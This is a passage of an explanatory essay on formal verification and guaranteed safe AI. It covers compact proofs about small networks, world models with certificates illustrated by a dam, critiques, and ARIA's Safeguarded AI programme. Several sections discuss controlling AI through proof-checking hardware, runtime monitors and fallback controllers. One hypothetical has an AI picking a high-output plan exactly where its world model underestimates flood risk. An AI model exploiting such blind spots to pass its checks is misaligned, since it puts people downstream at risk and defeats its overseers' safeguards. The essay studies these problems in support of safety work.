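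A proof has to assume that every part of the network left unexplained introduces the largest error it could. If 100 parts each introduce an error of up to 1, in unrelated directions, the total will typically be around 10, but the proof must allow for 100. Gross's team found this problem even in their one-layer networks. Approximating the attention calculation as a whole caused only a small error, but approximating each of its four component matrices separately made the worst-case error so large that the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out, in which case no amount of understanding would produce a short proof of this kind.

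### What failed proofs can reveal

Later work shows that such proofs can also test explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that predict the result of performing two rearrangements of five objects, one after the other. Earlier researchers had proposed two different explanations of how such networks work. Wu's team developed a third, which combined parts of both, and turned it into a proof:

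1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads its rivals in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

For 45 of 100 networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all 14,400 inputs. For about half the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these turned out not to follow the explanation. The proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

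That explanation had passed an experimental test, in which researchers altered parts of a network and observed the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a network that couldn't work in the proposed way, and the results again appeared to support the explanation. A strong guarantee is therefore better evidence for an explanation than those experiments were. A weak guarantee is less informative, because the explanation might be correct but incomplete, or the proof might understate what can be guaranteed.

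Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled the layers that Gross's networks lacked, which process each position separately. Their networks added numbers as on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the main processing layer and what comes out, but had checked the step in between only by trying every input. Yip's team found that its neurons approximate an integral:

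∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π,

where a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency the network has learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. The result is largest when c equals a + b on the clock, so the right answer gets the highest score. With this explanation, Yip's team could limit the layer's error in time proportional to the number of its weights, without running it on every pair of numbers.

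### How close are proofs to language models?

The networks in all three studies had one attention layer, one hidden layer, or one of each. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that compact proofs still work only on small models. It says the same of methods that find a circuit (a small part of a network responsible for some behaviour) and prove that the circuit agrees with the whole network over a range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents such a method for vision models.

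Researchers working on transformers have accordingly narrowed their aims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program within a stated domain, and explicitly excludes verification of whole language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention, such as that the same few words keep receiving the most attention, which hold for a limited range of changes to one input.

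The largest system in this group is TinyLlama, a language model with roughly a billion weights. *BlockCert* (2025) divides it into blocks, replaces them with extracted versions, and combines the blocks' certificates into one for the whole model. Lean has checked the theorem behind this method. The theorem assumes a limit on each block's error, but for TinyLlama those limits come from measurements on sample inputs. The error on an unusual input could exceed them, so the result isn't a proof about the model's behavior on every input.

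If proofs became possible for the bank's model, they could cover more than accuracy, because Gross and colleagues' method works with any exactly defined measure of performance. The bank could try to prove that, for at least 99% of possible applicants, changing the postcode would leave the decision the same. With such a proof, the auditor would no longer depend on a sample of altered files, though somebody would still have to decide which applicants count as possible.

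### Stating what the network must do

Such a property has to reach the verifier in terms of the scaled numbers that the network receives, where €3,000 a month might become 0.3. *Vehicle* (2024) calls the missing link between these numbers and the quantities they represent the embedding gap, and describes a domain-specific language designed to bridge it. An expert states the property once, in the problem's own terms, and the tool passes it to the software that trains the network, an automatic verifier and a proof assistant. The verifier can establish what the network does, and the proof assistant can use that result in a larger proof about the system around it.

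The demonstration uses a small neural network that steers a car. The verifier proves a property of the network, and the proof assistant combines that property with a model of the car's motion to prove that the car stays on the road. *Vehicle* calls this a toy example. A real car's surroundings behave in far more complicated ways, and its controller would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination.

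## Can decisions about the physical world come with proofs?

A proof that a car stays on the road needs a description of the car, the road and anything that might get in the way. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general way to build such proofs for AI systems. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
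- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes that the AI, or a plan it proposes, meets the specification under the world model, and supplies a certificate that others can check.

The verifier takes the whole world model as a premise, just as the solver took the facts in Charlie's file.

### A proof about a dam

Suppose an AI controls the gate of a dam. The reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water, and the specification is that it must never overflow. Under the world model, between 0 and 10 million cubic metres flow in each day. The AI proposes to release 12 million cubic metres on any day when the morning level is above 80 million, and otherwise to keep the gate shut.

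The certificate is a single number, 90 million, which the level is supposed never to exceed. A checker has to confirm three things, here in millions of cubic metres:

1. The level is at most 90 today.
2. If the level is at most 90 one morning, it is at most 90 the next. From 80 or less, it can rise to 90 at most. From anywhere between 80 and 90, it drops by 12 and then rises by at most 10.
3. A level of 90 is below the 100 at which the reservoir overflows.

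The reservoir therefore never overflows, however many days pass. The checker doesn't have to simulate any weather.

Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the AI itself can remain a black box if the verifier checks what the AI proposes. They contrast this with extracting a readable program from a network and proving things about that program. They suspect that a readable world model will often be easier to get than a readable program. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

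If nobody can rule out harm completely, a certificate can instead limit its probability. Dalrymple's group give examples of very different difficulty:

| Task | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another programming language | The permitted inputs and what an attacker can do | The new program does what the old one did and lacks certain security flaws |
| Driving a car | The car's parts, other road users, the road and the weather | A ranked set of driving rules |
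| Screening orders for DNA | How molecular structure relates to disease | Reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin |
| Stabilising the climate | How the climate responds to interventions | Keep the climate stable and ecosystems healthy |

A programmer could write the first world model today for many programs. Nobody can yet write a complete version of the third.

### Is proof the only safe path?

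Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over an AI more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want proof-checking built into hardware. A DNA synthesiser or a drone would not operate without a proof of safety, and an AI chip would not run uncertified programs. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

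Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement can be proved from given axioms if it holds in every situation the axioms allow. They infer that if a computer system can't be proved safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

This is convincing for a system that the axioms describe completely. For the dam, it means that if the specification has no proof, some sequence of events allowed by the world model ends in an overflow. But that sequence might never occur in reality, and a proof wouldn't cover events missing from the world model, such as a landslide into the reservoir. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that a physical device can differ from its formal description, and they list bounding the resulting errors as an open problem.

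They also predicted that AI would soon get much better at finding proofs, and it has, as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. That removes one obstacle to their plan but doesn't supply the world models.

### When the world model is slightly wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that, under the world model, a plan for the dam causes a flood with a probability of at most one in a million. Suppose also that the true probability of any event differs from the model's by at most 0.01. Then:

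true probability of a flood ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001

The proof therefore guarantees only that the chance of a flood is at most about one in 100. A better proof can reduce only the 0.000001 limit on the chance of a flood within the model. Even a proof that the model rules out floods entirely would leave the 0.01 that comes from the model's error. If better data reduced that error to 0.0001, the original proof would guarantee a limit of 0.000101, about 100 times lower.

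The true risk may be much smaller than the limit, but the proof can't show this, because the model might have left out a landslide with a 1% chance of happening.

Measuring such small errors directly takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a million trials, one needs about three million independent trials without a failure. Dalrymple's group give the example of a car that drives a million miles without help from its test driver. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing that test. They add that the result might no longer apply if other drivers started driving more aggressively around such cars.

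Errors can also build up over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 per day, this lower bound is 97% for a month but only 69% for a year. They suggest approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps if people use each renewal to correct the world model, but renewing the same model every month would leave the bound for the year at 69%.

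Using the model to choose a plan creates a further problem. Suppose the model is accurate for 990 of 1,000 possible plans but greatly underestimates the risk of flooding for the other ten, all of which keep the reservoir very full. The model is probably right about a plan chosen at random. But a full reservoir generates more electricity, so an AI looking for the most productive plan with a valid certificate may pick one of the ten. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of AI systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. A limit of 0.01 is useful only if it holds for every plan the AI might propose.

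### Biology and people

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that the most serious AI threats involve things nobody can model well enough. He writes that researchers would have to simulate a new virus in a human body for years to predict precisely how it would affect people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the missing knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

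One reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple's group suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list, without simulating the human body. The guarantee would be useful, but it wouldn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

In reply to Dickson, Omohundro pointed out that engineers build bridges with confidence by following established design rules. An AI could design a bridge and supply a Lean proof that the design follows those rules. The proof would save an engineer from checking the design, but confidence in the rules themselves comes from theory and long experience. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. There is no comparable record for engineered viruses.

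People are also hard to predict, but a world model can allow for everything they might do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds in every case. Dalrymple's group recommend such conservative models. The dam's model is one, since it allows any inflow up to 10 million without assigning probabilities. If the real inflow stays within that range, the proof holds exactly.

However, a very cautious model may leave few useful plans. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. If the model assumes that pedestrians might run at 3 metres per second in any direction, they can cover 6 metres in that time, and the car would have to slow down for almost anyone on a nearby pavement. If the model instead assumes that people on the pavement stay there, the car can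 keep moving, but the guarantee doesn't cover someone who steps into the road. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that models of complex situations can be both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to prove anything useful. The car example shows why this is difficult, although the dam example shows that it is possible in a simple case.

### Harms nobody has written down

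The dam's specification covers only overflowing, so it would allow the gate to release 12 million cubic metres of water in one morning onto people fishing downstream. An engineer who thinks of this can add a limit on sudden releases, but the proof can't reveal harms that nobody has thought of.

A commenter on Dickson's post illustrated the problem with software. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended and resists attack. It is much harder to prove that its ordinary messages won't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the proof would require a description of every system the program might affect. The commenter expects the problem to be far worse in biology.

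Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" has no agreed definition and recommend starting with specific harms. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, nobody has exactly defined a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, but an engineer can state that the car must not hit anyone. Proving this still requires the world model to include an assumption about how often the camera fails to detect people.

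Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. He shows that even simplified forms of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem still always has a certificate that a program can check quickly, however hard it was to find. But quick checking doesn't help with the separate problem of deciding what to specify.

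### Measurements and adversaries

Even with a perfect theory of physics, an exact simulation needs measurements of the system's initial state. Dickson notes that a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes, so nobody will soon have the measurements to simulate a person exactly.

Many proofs need much less. If the dam's gauge may be wrong by up to 3 million cubic metres, the same policy keeps the true level at or below 93 instead of 90. When the gauge shows 80 or less, the true level is at most 83 and can rise to 93. When the gauge shows more than 80, the gate opens and the level falls.

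Omohundro gives the example of a weight oscillating on a spring. Without friction, its total energy E stays constant, and the energy in the spring, ½kx², can't exceed E. Here k is the stiffness of the spring and x is the weight's distance from its resting position. If k is 2 newtons per metre and E is at most 4 joules, the weight never moves more than 2 metres from rest. Proving this doesn't require knowing where the weight started or simulating its motion. A critic replied that brains and large neural networks probably have no such simple laws. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but he wants to prove that it stays within limits imposed from outside.

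Adversaries make every gap more serious because they look for cases that the world model gets wrong. An event that the model missed might have only a 1% chance of happening by accident, but an adversary may be able to cause it deliberately. Dalrymple's group note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily confirm that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. He expects such guarantees to require continual physical inspections.

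Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting machines with sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys the machines need to operate. But they say it is an open problem to prove that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and a saboteur could easily disable a machine by triggering the erasure.

### Monitoring and fallback controllers

A storm could bring 25 million cubic metres of water in one day, far more than the dam's world model allows. If the level starts at 80, the gate stays shut and the reservoir overflows at 100. The proof is still valid, but it rests on a false premise about how much water can arrive in a day.

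Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the assumptions hold while the AI runs, and switching to a trustworthy backup when they don't. Suppose gauges upstream detect any inflow above 10 before it arrives, and a simple controller then opens an emergency spillway that drains 20 a day. Even if 30 flows in, the net gain is at most 10, so the original proof still applies. The dam can now handle three times as much inflow, but its safety also depends on the gauges working and the spillway opening in time.

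The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. This answers another objection from the commenter who doubts that useful cautious models exist, who says monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The monitor can check only what its sensors measure, so it might miss a crack in the dam.

Some systems can't simply be switched off. A driverless car on a motorway needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop. In Dalrymple's example, the backup has to satisfy fewer safety rules than the main controller and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

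The monitor must also act early enough. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that filters which block unsafe actions don't ensure continuous control over successive steps unless they are part of the planning. For example, a filter that checks only one second ahead might let a car drive towards a wall until it can no longer stop. A reliable filter allows an action only if the backup could still take over safely afterwards.

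### What engineers have proved about real machines

Engineers already use proofs for aircraft and spacecraft, but the proofs usually cover the computer rather than the physical flight. Dickson describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked part of the navigation system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The laboratory used a tool that could search every state of the design for violations of the specified properties, assuming legal inputs. The check did not cover the parachute, the Martian weather or the failure of a transistor on the way. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to programming and software, so most of the risk would remain even if the programs were perfect.

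Deliberate attacks are a tougher test. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to build vehicles that resist hacking. Ammann (2026) reports in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that HACMS's formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

One of these components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. The original seL4 proof, from 2009, establishes that the kernel's C code always behaves as its formal specification describes. It assumes that the compiler, some code written in the processor's own instructions, and the hardware work correctly.

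The proof rules out one kind of cause of an accident, a programming error in the kernel's C code. It doesn't cover rotors or wind, so it can't show that the helicopter will stay in the air. The attacks provide separate evidence about the complete system, including parts that the proof assumes work correctly, but they can't show that every other attack would fail.

### A shared language for world models

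ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to extend such guarantees to systems like power grids. Dalrymple led it until Nora Ammann took over as director.

A model of a power grid has to combine differential equations for currents, probabilities for wind, discrete rules for switches, and possibly a neural network for the controller. Each kind of description has its own domain-specific language. ARIA's researchers are developing a common language in which people and AI systems can express and combine all of them. According to ARIA's page on its funded projects, the language should also cover specifications and certificates, so that a program can check that a controller and a world model together satisfy a specification.

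The common language would ensure that "voltage" means the same thing in the model and the specification, but it can't show that the model describes the real grid correctly. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so the programme is also building tools to help people examine them. She also lists the problem of convincing a regulator that a certificate belongs to the system in question.

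The programme has changed direction since it began. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for AI. In November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* reported that the agency had stopped a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Under Ammann's thesis, the £18 million set aside for specialised AI goes to the modelling and proof tools instead.

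In 2026 ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Its programme page *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. The agency gives the rapid progress of AI as its reason, and Ammann adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. Neither claims that guarantees for physical systems have proved impossible, but fewer teams will now test whether they can be achieved.

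The physical projects already under way will continue to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a method for coordinating large numbers of devices connected to the electricity grid. ARIA's programme page does not yet report any physical system operating under a certified guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices.
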